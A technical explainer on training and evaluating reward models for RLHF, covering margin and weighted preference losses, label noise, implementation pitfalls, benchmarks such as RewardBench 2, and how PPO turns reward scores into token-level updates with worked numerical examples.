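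*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises both modifications as ad hoc because neither comes from a model of how people assign strength labels. A calculation supports the criticism by showing that the margin loss is not the negative logarithm of a label's probability. If it were, the probabilities of the six possible labels (slightly better, better and much better, in each direction) would add up to 1. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, they add up to 0.87 when the score gap is 0 and 1.07 when it is 1.

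The paper proposes ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In its usual form, the method assumes that the labeller perceives the score gap with some random error and picks the label whose interval contains the perceived gap. Training learns the boundaries between the intervals along with the scores. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0 to 1 and "much better" starts at 2. At a score gap of 1, the loss has a slope of +0.231 for "slightly better", so training narrows the gap, which is a little wide for that label. For "much better", the slope is −0.731, so training widens the gap.

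Rating regression also fixes the level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry losses do not. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 mostly gives scores in that range, so a team can discard every response below 2, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the chosen response in its pair as the rejected one. The drawback of regression is that the model has to fit each labeller's use of the scale, which is why Ziegler and colleagues gave up ratings.

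### Meta's experience with margins

Meta's labellers marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). The team trained helpfulness reward models with no margin, with small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels, and with large ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are their accuracies on held-out comparisons:

| Strength of the preference | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
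|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain is about half a point on average and largest on the clearest pairs. *Llama 2* also reports that the margin made scores more extreme, splitting them into two clusters, and that a larger margin made the split more pronounced. This is expected from the slopes above, since a margin keeps pushing pairs apart after the plain loss has nearly stopped. *Llama 2* warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

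A year later Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin's benefit diminished as the data grew. One possible reason is that a model with many similar pairs can learn differences in quality from how often people choose each kind of response. The labels may also have become less informative. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" pairs, which have a margin of zero, rose sharply as the chat models improved. Meta still made some use of differences in quality for Llama 3 by removing pairs with similar responses before training.

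Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that the most common practice is to reduce strength labels to chosen and rejected, and that the alternatives haven't become standard. Lambert notes elsewhere that methods that train the policy directly on preferences, such as variants of DPO, use margins more heavily.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Before *HelpSteer2-Preference*, comparisons of Bradley-Terry training with rating regression used mismatched data, because public datasets had been collected for one method or the other. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had annotators provide both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie.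 Three to five people judged most pairs.

The team averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and rounded the result. It discarded pairs on which those three labels differed by more than two points (10%) and pairs whose average rounded to zero (22%). That left 7,118 pairs, a small dataset for the field.

The two formats agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that separately collected ratings and choices conflicted more than half the time. Rating both responses just before comparing them probably made these annotators more consistent. The preferences still added information, because annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

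All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on all five qualities scored 92.4. The team trained each Bradley-Terry model twice, once starting directly from Llama and once from the helpfulness regression model.

| Bradley-Terry loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
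|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best Bradley-Terry model (92.7) and the best regression model (93.0) scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. Training with regression first and then Bradley-Terry did better than either alone, but the reverse order gave only 92.2. The gain seems to have come from new information, since turning the old ratings into pairs and training on those gave 92.9, no better than the regression model.

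These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about half a point. The team also tried three learning rates for each model and up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the checkpoint that scored highest on RewardBench. Weights scored higher than margins in both columns, which makes the advantage more credible, but repeating the experiment with several random seeds would give better evidence.

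In the team's final step, ExPO, they took the change in weights from the regression model to the combined model and extended it further in the same direction. This raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was second among the models in the paper, with 93.8. Skywork's model led the Chat-Hard category by 91.4 to 85.7, but mostly because of items for which GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers. On the items with human answers, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other.

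After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 of its prompts shared a phrase of seven or more words with RewardBench prompts. Without those prompts, the model that had scored 93.7 scored 93.3. The ranking also reflects only one leaderboard on one day. Newer tests have since appeared, including RewardBench 2 (2025), and accuracy on any of these tests only partly predicts how useful a reward model will be in training.

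Strength labels made little difference when Wang and colleagues used them to train policies directly with DPO. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, which uses an AI judge to score responses to difficult user requests and has a margin of error of about three points. DPO scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the weighted loss. When the reward model that scored 94.1 supplied the rewards, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without a critic, reached 85.0.

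### Weak and wrong labels

Most datasets don't label preference strength, but a team can estimate it with reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, shuffling the data for each one. They estimated each pair's preference strength as the score gap between the two responses, averaged across the ten models.

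The average gap was 9.16 for a prompt asking for a singer's home address, where the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. It was 0.003 for a prompt about starting a running routine, where one response asked what kind of running interested the user and the other asked what kind of program they wanted. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had been trained on those labels.

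To test whether negative gaps indicate wrong labels, the Fudan University team had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. The team also ranked the data by gap and trained new reward models on separate tenths. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on either of the next two did about as well as chance. The tenth with the highest gaps did not produce the best model, apparently because superficial patterns are enough to distinguish the responses in those pairs.

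Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth turned harmful data into useful data, which is good evidence that many of those labels were wrong by the standard of the other labels and of GPT-4. It doesn't show that every one was a mistake, since ten models trained on the same data will also give low scores to labels that reflect a sincere minority opinion.

Label smoothing is a gentler treatment. If α is the assumed probability that a label is wrong, the loss is:

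smoothed loss = −(1 − α) ln σ(d) − α ln σ(−d)

With α = 0.1, the loss at a gap of 1 is 0.413 and the slope is −0.169. Adding a margin m raises the gap at which the slope reverses from 2.197 to m + 2.197. Each preference strength therefore has a different finite target, 3.2 for "slightly better" and 5.2 for "much better". This may be why the Fudan team found the combination particularly effective on the strongest pairs, where a margin alone brought only minor gains.

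Xie and colleagues got lower RewardBench accuracy when they smoothed every label. That result is compatible with the Fudan team's recommendation to smooth noisy labels only if one can identify them accurately.

The team then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. With the plain loss, and with a margin alone, the policy's divergence from the reference model rose rapidly and erratically late in training. It rose steadily when the reward model had learned from reversed or smoothed labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better than the baseline on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests. Here, correcting bad labels did more for stability than adding a margin. (The paper's printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on the gradient. This is presumably a misprint, because the experiments show an effect.)

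Some later work looks for ways to keep weak pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them in DPO-style training, and reports win rates about six points above all its baselines with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO-style training trains a policy directly, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

### Whether strength labels are too noisy to use

People may agree that A is better than B but disagree about how much better. A loss that uses the strength of preference then adds noise to a consistent ranking. NVIDIA's raw data partly support this. Agreement among annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.489. But this measure combines disagreement about direction with disagreement about strength, so it can't show which was noisier. Filtering raised kappa to 0.878, partly because the team kept the labels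 that were closest together.

Removing disputed labels improved the reward model. When the NVIDIA team put back the pairs with widely spread labels, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. But with this filtering, the model learns nothing from the questions people disagree on most.

Even an imprecise strength label can be useful, because it indicates how far to trust the order. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more often on clearly different pairs, and its final helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of "significantly better" choices correctly but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. Weighting the loss by strength gives the least reliable comparisons the least influence. A margin depends more on the label's numerical value being right, since that value sets the distance between the scores. This could explain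 why weights worked better than margins in NVIDIA's tests.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several losses on a 27-billion-parameter model, all acting on the gap between chosen and rejected scores, and found that plain Bradley-Terry gave the best balance across RewardBench's categories. It used about 80,000 pairs, over ten times as many as NVIDIA had. Together with Meta's experience, this suggests that recording how much better one response is helps most when pairs are scarce, although the three teams' models and data differed in other ways.

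Other researchers avoid numerical ratings of preference strength. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's own confidence, to save the cost of human labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences, possibly on different prompts, is stronger, and requires the stronger preference to have at least as large a margin as the weaker one.

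*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also uses only the order of strengths. The signal of strength can be indirect, such as how quickly a labeller answered, since quick answers often indicate strong preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as one labeller's answers. It sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, adds a dummy item with a fixed gap of 0 at the end, and applies the Plackett-Luce loss to the score gaps instead of the scores.

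Suppose a group contains one strong and one weak preference, and the reward model gives both pairs a gap of 1. The loss is 1.175. Its slope with respect to the gap is −0.578 for the strong pair and +0.153 for the weak one, so training widens the first gap and narrows the second. No one has to decide how many points "much better" is worth. If a group has only one comparison, the loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so data without a strength signal can be used in the same training run.

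In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, so the advantage came from the strength signal. Kaufmann and colleagues also report better data efficiency on language tasks, where they used agreement between annotators as the signal. Real response times may be less informative than simulated ones, because a labeller can be slow either because the decision is close or because a response is long.

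## Running the training and checking the reward model

The training program is much the same whichever loss is chosen, and several of its details are easy to get wrong. A finished reward model needs more than one check before a team uses its scores to train a policy.

### From language model to reward model

The team first replaces the language model's output layer with a linear layer that returns one number. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, the new layer has only 2,048 weights and perhaps a bias term.

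The score is the output at the last token, because a language model processes text from left to right and only the final hidden state depends on the whole response. The new layer also outputs a number at every other position, but the loss doesn't use those numbers. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation work in open code and printed the outputs for one summary that ends in "leave me alone?". The outputs lie between about −7 and −4 over the opening words, then rise to −1.83 at "alone" and 0.24 at the question mark. The summary's score is 0.65, the output at the end-of-text token, which marks where the response stops.

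All the other weights come from an existing model. According to the appendix to the InstructGPT paper, the final reward model started, mostly for historical reasons, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between starting models, even between fine-tuned versions from the same family.

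The new layer starts with random weights. Stiennon and colleagues' code draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the size of the hidden state. Their paper omits the square root, as Huang and colleagues point out. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, each about 1 in size, the code gives starting scores with a standard deviation of about 1, while the paper's formula would give about 0.02.

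Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order. At all three model sizes tested, the rewards implied by the DPO models' token probabilities predicted held-out choices less accurately than the reward models did.

### The training loop

Each training step takes a batch of prompts with their ranked responses. The program scores every response once, forms all the pairs in which the labeller had a preference, and averages the pairwise losses for each prompt. It then makes one update from the average over the prompts. In this sketch, rank 1 is the best:

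```
for batch in batches(shuffle(prompts), size=64):
    losses = []
    for p in batch:
        score = {y: reward_model(p.text, y) for y in p.responses}
        pairs = [(a, b) for a in p.responses for b in p.responses
                 if p.rank[a] < p.rank[b]]        # tied pairs drop out
        if pairs:
            losses.append(mean(-log(sigmoid(score[a] - score[b]))
                               for a, b in pairs))
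    update(reward_model, mean(losses))
```

The code shuffles prompts rather than individual pairs because shuffling pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit within a single pass. Each response appears in several pairs, so if those pairs are spread across batches, the model updates on the same response several times, much as it would with extra passes through the data. If all the pairs from a prompt are in one batch, each response contributes to a single update.

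Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and log loss with this arrangement, but give no figures. Some of the gain may come from averaging the loss per prompt. Lambert notes that this keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss.

Keeping the pairs together also takes less compute. Nine responses need nine forward passes (runs of the network on an input), and all 36 pairs reuse those nine scores. Processing each pair separately would take 36 passes by the paper's count, or 72 if scoring each of its two responses counts as a pass.

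| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang's summarisation models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 billion | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion |
| Training data | 33,207 prompts, 4 to 9 responses each | 92,858 pairs |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000009 | 0.000003 |
| Batch | 64 prompts, at most 2,304 pairs | 64 pairs |
| Updates in total | about 519 | about 1,451 |

A batch reaches the limit of 2,304 pairs when each of its 64 prompts has nine responses with no ties, which gives 36 pairs per prompt. Both projects lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, and InstructGPT's ended at 10% of its starting value. Changing InstructGPT's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra passes through the data quickly raised the validation loss.

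Malik and colleagues found, against the usual advice, that training for more than one pass can help. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' result, because they describe a rise in log loss, whereas Malik and colleagues tested accuracy on a benchmark. A model that becomes overconfident on its second pass can have a higher log loss and still put more pairs in the right order. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that validation loss got worse after one pass of supervised fine-tuning, but they trained for 16 passes because the extra passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

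A lower validation loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. For InstructGPT, 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower loss than the 6-billion-parameter one, but in preliminary experiments the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

### Padding and end-of-text tokens

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many programs use the end-of-text token for this, but Huang and colleagues advise against it because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding. It would then ignore the real end-of-text token too, and the model might never learn to stop.

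The same shortcut can make a program read the reward model's score from the wrong place. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and steps back one position. If the padding and end-of-text tokens are identical, the code reads the score at the token before the end-of-text token. For the summary that ends in "leave me alone?", it would return 0.24 instead of 0.65, without an error message.

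A response cut off at the length limit has no end-of-text token. The reward model's last output then comes from a position where the loss never trained it to give a score, so the PPO program needs a separate rule for such responses.

Reward-model training puts padding on the right, after the response, but generating text in PPO requires it on the left, before the prompt. In both cases, the program has to mask the padding so that the network ignores it. When this was done correctly, the average score from Huang and colleagues' largest model differed by only about 0.0005 between left and right padding.

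If a Reddit post exceeded the limit of 512 tokens, the code removed its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence, which shortened one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because PPO compares token probabilities from separate runs of the policy and dropout would change them at random. They turned it off for the reward model too, for consistency.

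### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The held-out pairs should come from new prompts, and preferably from new users. The InstructGPT team split its data by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally contested, about 84% of labellers would take the majority side on each pair, and a perfect reward model would predict 84% of individual choices. If labellers agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the others, the limit would be about 73%. A reward model with 72% accuracy could be within a point of the limit or more than ten points below it, depending on how the disagreement is distributed.

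Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gap. If the model scores the worse response 0.1 higher than the better one, the log loss for that pair is 0.74, and if it scores it 5 higher, the log loss is 5.01, but each pair counts as one mistake. Log loss therefore shows when a model is becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between batches of labels. Huang and colleagues' reward models had accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, from smallest to largest. The smallest was right 50.8% of the time on one batch and 77.1% on another. The validation set was demanding, with summaries from 241 pairings of models or other sources, compared with 47 in the training set. The largest model's accuracy was almost as high on news articles (68.6%), although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

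Accuracy also varied with the confidence label that came with each choice. These are the largest model's results:

| Confidence label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The confidence scale probably has two ends, with 1 for a strong preference for one summary and 9 for a strong preference for the other. There is no label 5, and accuracy falls towards the middle from both sides. If so, the reward model is most accurate where people were surest, as one would expect. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and were puzzled that accuracy was so high there.

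Comparing a reward model with an outside judge can reveal problems that accuracy misses. On the same data, GPT-3.5 agreed with the two larger reward models 72.6% and 76.7% of the time, but with the smallest only about 40%. The smallest model predicted the human labels better than chance, so it must have learned something about them, but apparently not what GPT-3.5 was judging. GPT-3.5 has biases too, so disagreement with it doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong, but it is a reason to read some of the responses.

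### Calibration

Calibration is how well the probabilities computed from the score gaps match people's choices. To check it, a team groups held-out pairs by the size of the gap and calculates the accuracy in each group. The model should order pairs with a gap of 2 correctly 88% of the time. If it orders only 75% of them correctly, it is overconfident. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1, so dividing all the scores by about 1.8 would correct this without changing any ranking.

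In Huang and colleagues' models, accuracy rose with the gap but did not match the predicted probabilities well. They suggest that the varied validation set caused the mismatch. If so, a single correction wouldn't be enough, because the same gap would correspond to different accuracies for summaries from different sources.

### New labellers and longer responses

A reward model may learn the habits of the people who labelled its data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeated this for each group with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of labellers in the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy.

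The drop of 2.8 points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But the team's members had passed a screening test that included agreement with the researchers' rankings, and they followed the same instructions. The result therefore doesn't show how well a reward model would predict the preferences of people chosen in another way.

Reward models may also learn to favour long responses. In the summarisation data, the median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30, so length carried only a little information. It could carry much more in other datasets. If labellers preferred the longer response in 60% of pairs, a reward model that only counted tokens would have an accuracy of 60%, which could look like modest success. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won would reveal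 the problem, because the model would get all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. A large difference in accuracy between these groups is a warning sign in any reward model.

### Different seeds, different scores

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different reward models because the new layer's starting weights and the order of the data are random. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four seeds, and the table gives the average and standard deviation across them.

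| Model size | Mean score on the validation set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

The mean score varies a lot between seeds, but accuracy hardly changes. The loss doesn't fix the mean score, so each run ends up with a different one. Shifting the scores before PPO removes this difference.

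Shifting the scores can't remove disagreement about the gaps between responses. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) compared the scores from ten reward models on the preferred responses in RewardBench. For a typical response, the variance of the ten scores was between 3 and 4, or a standard deviation of almost 2 points. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied from model to model. This variance between models is separate from rating spread and rater disagreement, and it can be large even when all raters agree.

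The experiment trained ten output layers together on one shared 2-billion-parameter Gemma model whose other weights stayed frozen, although the paper's introduction describes ten independently trained models. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from the layers' random starting weights. Ten fully retrained models might disagree more, because their underlying networks would also differ, or they might disagree less if longer training reduced the influence of the starting weights.

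Banerjee and Gopalan then used each of the ten models to train GPT-2 policies with PPO, and scored the policies with a larger reward model. Ordinary PPO raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.34, but scores varied widely between policies. A cautious version, with a larger KL penalty on responses where the ten models disagreed, gave more consistent scores but an average of only 0.22.

The follow-up paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), reports an average score of 0.34 for the cautious version, against 0.31 for ordinary PPO. Only 5% of the cautious policies scored below the original GPT-2, compared with 29% of the ordinary PPO policies. However, the paper describes training on the ten models' average score, so the differences among its policies would come from PPO's randomness. The 2024 experiment is the better test of how results vary with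 the reward model a team happens to get.

### What the benchmarks measure

A team's own validation data can't show how its reward model compares with others, so researchers have built public tests such as *RewardBench* (2024). According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), later tests include RM-Bench, which checks whether a model can detect small changes in content without being affected by differences in style, and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios.

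RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. Random scores would succeed 25% of the time. If a model had an independent 90% chance of scoring the correct response above each wrong one, it would rank the correct response first only 73% of the time.

The table compares the best model in Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge.

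| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | complies or refuses appropriately | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | stays on the topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
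| Ties | 102 | one of several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones. Otherwise, PPO could push a policy towards always answering "red".

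RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness rather than taste. For example, a program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, and two language models have to agree on whether a response is factual. Malik and colleagues chose this approach because preferences are subjective. A reward model could therefore predict its own labellers' preferences well and still score poorly on the benchmark.

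The average gives each domain equal weight, so one prompt about precise instructions counts as much as three about focus. Because some domains have so few prompts, sampling error alone is about one point on the Skywork model's average, so its two-point lead over the runner-up, a 72-billion-parameter judge model, is not decisive.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scored 93.8 on RewardBench and 75.8 on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues published these results in 2025, so the best score in 2026 is at least 84.1 and may be higher. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses RewardBench 2, but its results aren't comparable with the 2025 ones because it gives judges all four responses together, leaves out the Ties domain and reserves 500 of the remaining prompts for developing its method.

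### How well benchmarks predict training results

A benchmark is useful for RLHF only if reward models with higher scores produce better policies. Scores on the original RewardBench stopped predicting policy quality reliably as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the models were used to train policies. Once several models score above 90%, the differences between their scores may depend more on the benchmark's particular examples and labels than on the models' general quality.

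Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Best-of-N sampling is close to what the benchmark tests. For PPO, they claim only that the score is a helpful signal. PPO results could get much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even when the reward model had a high score.

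The benchmark's responses come from 20 language models and some human writers, but in PPO a reward model compares many responses from a single policy. These are often more alike, and they change as training continues. The policy can also learn slowly if the reward model ranks its responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. A benchmark is therefore better for ruling out weak reward models than for choosing among the best. To choose among those, a team can have people label new responses from its own policy and then run a short PPO trial with each remaining candidate.

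## How reward scores become PPO updates

A reward model gives one score to a finished response, but the policy wrote that response one token at a time. PPO has to convert the score into a separate adjustment to the probability of each token. It first collects a batch of responses and works out how much better or worse each token turned out than expected. It then takes several gradient steps on the batch, discards it and samples a new one.

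### From a score to a reward

The policy writes a response to a prompt from the dataset, and the program stores the probability the policy gave each token. Suppose the reward model scores the finished response at 1.2. If the response had hit the length limit without an end-of-text token, its score would be meaningless. Huang and colleagues replace such scores with a fixed −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

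The program next runs the response through the frozen reference model and subtracts the reference model's log probability from the policy's. Suppose this log-ratio is 5. The policy is then e⁵, or 148, times as likely to write the response as the reference model is. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.02, the reward is:

reward = score − β × log-ratio = 1.2 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.1

If the policy is less likely than the reference model to write a response, the log-ratio is negative and the response gets a small bonus. The average log-ratio over many responses from the policy equals the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so this deduction is called the KL penalty.

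Ziegler and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps some variety in the policy's output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their fiction experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the program can apply the penalty token by token and add the score at the last one. Here is a four-token response with the same totals:

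| Token | Log-ratio | Reward at this token | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.04 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.03 | 1.16 |
| 4 (end of text) | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.01 = 1.19 | 1.19 |

### Values and advantages

A reward of 1.1 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.7, but bad on one where it usually gets 2. The value function provides this baseline. For any partly written response, it gives the average total reward still to come if the policy writes the rest. Its exact value is unknown, so the critic estimates it. If the critic's estimate before the first token is 0.7 and the reward is 1.1, that token's advantage is 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4.

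This subtraction is a special case of generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. The method starts from the change in prospects at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, V(t) is the critic's value before that token, and the value after the last token is zero. The discount γ shrinks later rewards. The advantage adds up the present and future changes, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per token:

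Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the critic's values before the four tokens are 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With γ = 1, the advantages are:

| Token | Value before it | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.24 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

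At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, so each token's advantage is the reward from that token onwards minus the critic's value estimate before it. At λ = 0 each token's advantage is just its own δ, which is negative for the first token because the critic's estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.5 after it. If the critic is right, the first token was a poor choice that later tokens made up for, but if it is wrong, training discourages a good opening.

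Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of λ and the discount as a trade-off between bias and variance. With λ = 1, errors in the critic don't bias the average update, but each advantage estimate includes noise from sampling every later token. A lower λ removes much of that noise but makes the update depend on the critic's accuracy. A discount below 1 introduces bias even if the critic is perfect.

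RLHF programs usually set γ to 1 because with γ = 0.99, the score at the end of a 500-token response would count for less than 1% at the first token. A low λ similarly weakens the score's direct effect on early tokens. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95 on summaries of at most 53 tokens. In a 53-token summary, the last δ has a weight of 7% in the first token's advantage, and the rest of the score's effect has to come through changes in the critic's estimates.

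The critic trains alongside the policy, and its loss is the squared difference between its value estimate and the reward that followed. For the first token, the loss is (0.7 − 1.1)² = 0.16, and the gradient raises the estimate toward 1.1. Ouyang's and Huang's teams both started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which already outputs a number for a piece of text. During training, the critic learns to predict the reward that will follow from an unfinished response.

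### The clipped objective

The program now has an advantage for every token and can adjust the policy. The simplest method raises the log probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, then discards the batch. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers want to take several steps on each batch. But the advantages apply to the policy that generated the batch, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps often damage the policy.

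PPO uses the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. The ratio is 1 before the first gradient step on that batch. A token whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.65 has a ratio of 1.3. The log-ratio in the KL penalty instead compares the policy with the reference model. The reference model stays fixed throughout training, while the old probabilities in the PPO ratio are replaced with each new batch.

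For each token, PPO maximises:

objective = min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Slope with respect to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
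| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.4 |

In the first row, the token turned out better than expected, and its probability has already risen by 30%. The objective stays at 0.48 if the ratio rises further, so this token's gradient is zero. In the second row, the token turned out worse than expected, and its probability has already fallen by 30%, so its gradient is also zero. In the last two rows, the tokens' probabilities have moved in the wrong direction. Taking the minimum keeps their gradients, so training can still reverse those changes.

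Clipping removes the incentive for a large change in a token's probability but doesn't prevent one. The policy's weights affect every token's probability, so an update driven by other tokens can move this token's ratio from 1.3 to 1.4. The limits are also relative to the token's probability when it was sampled. A token sampled at probability 0.01 loses its upward gradient above 0.012, whereas one sampled at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit of 1.2, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

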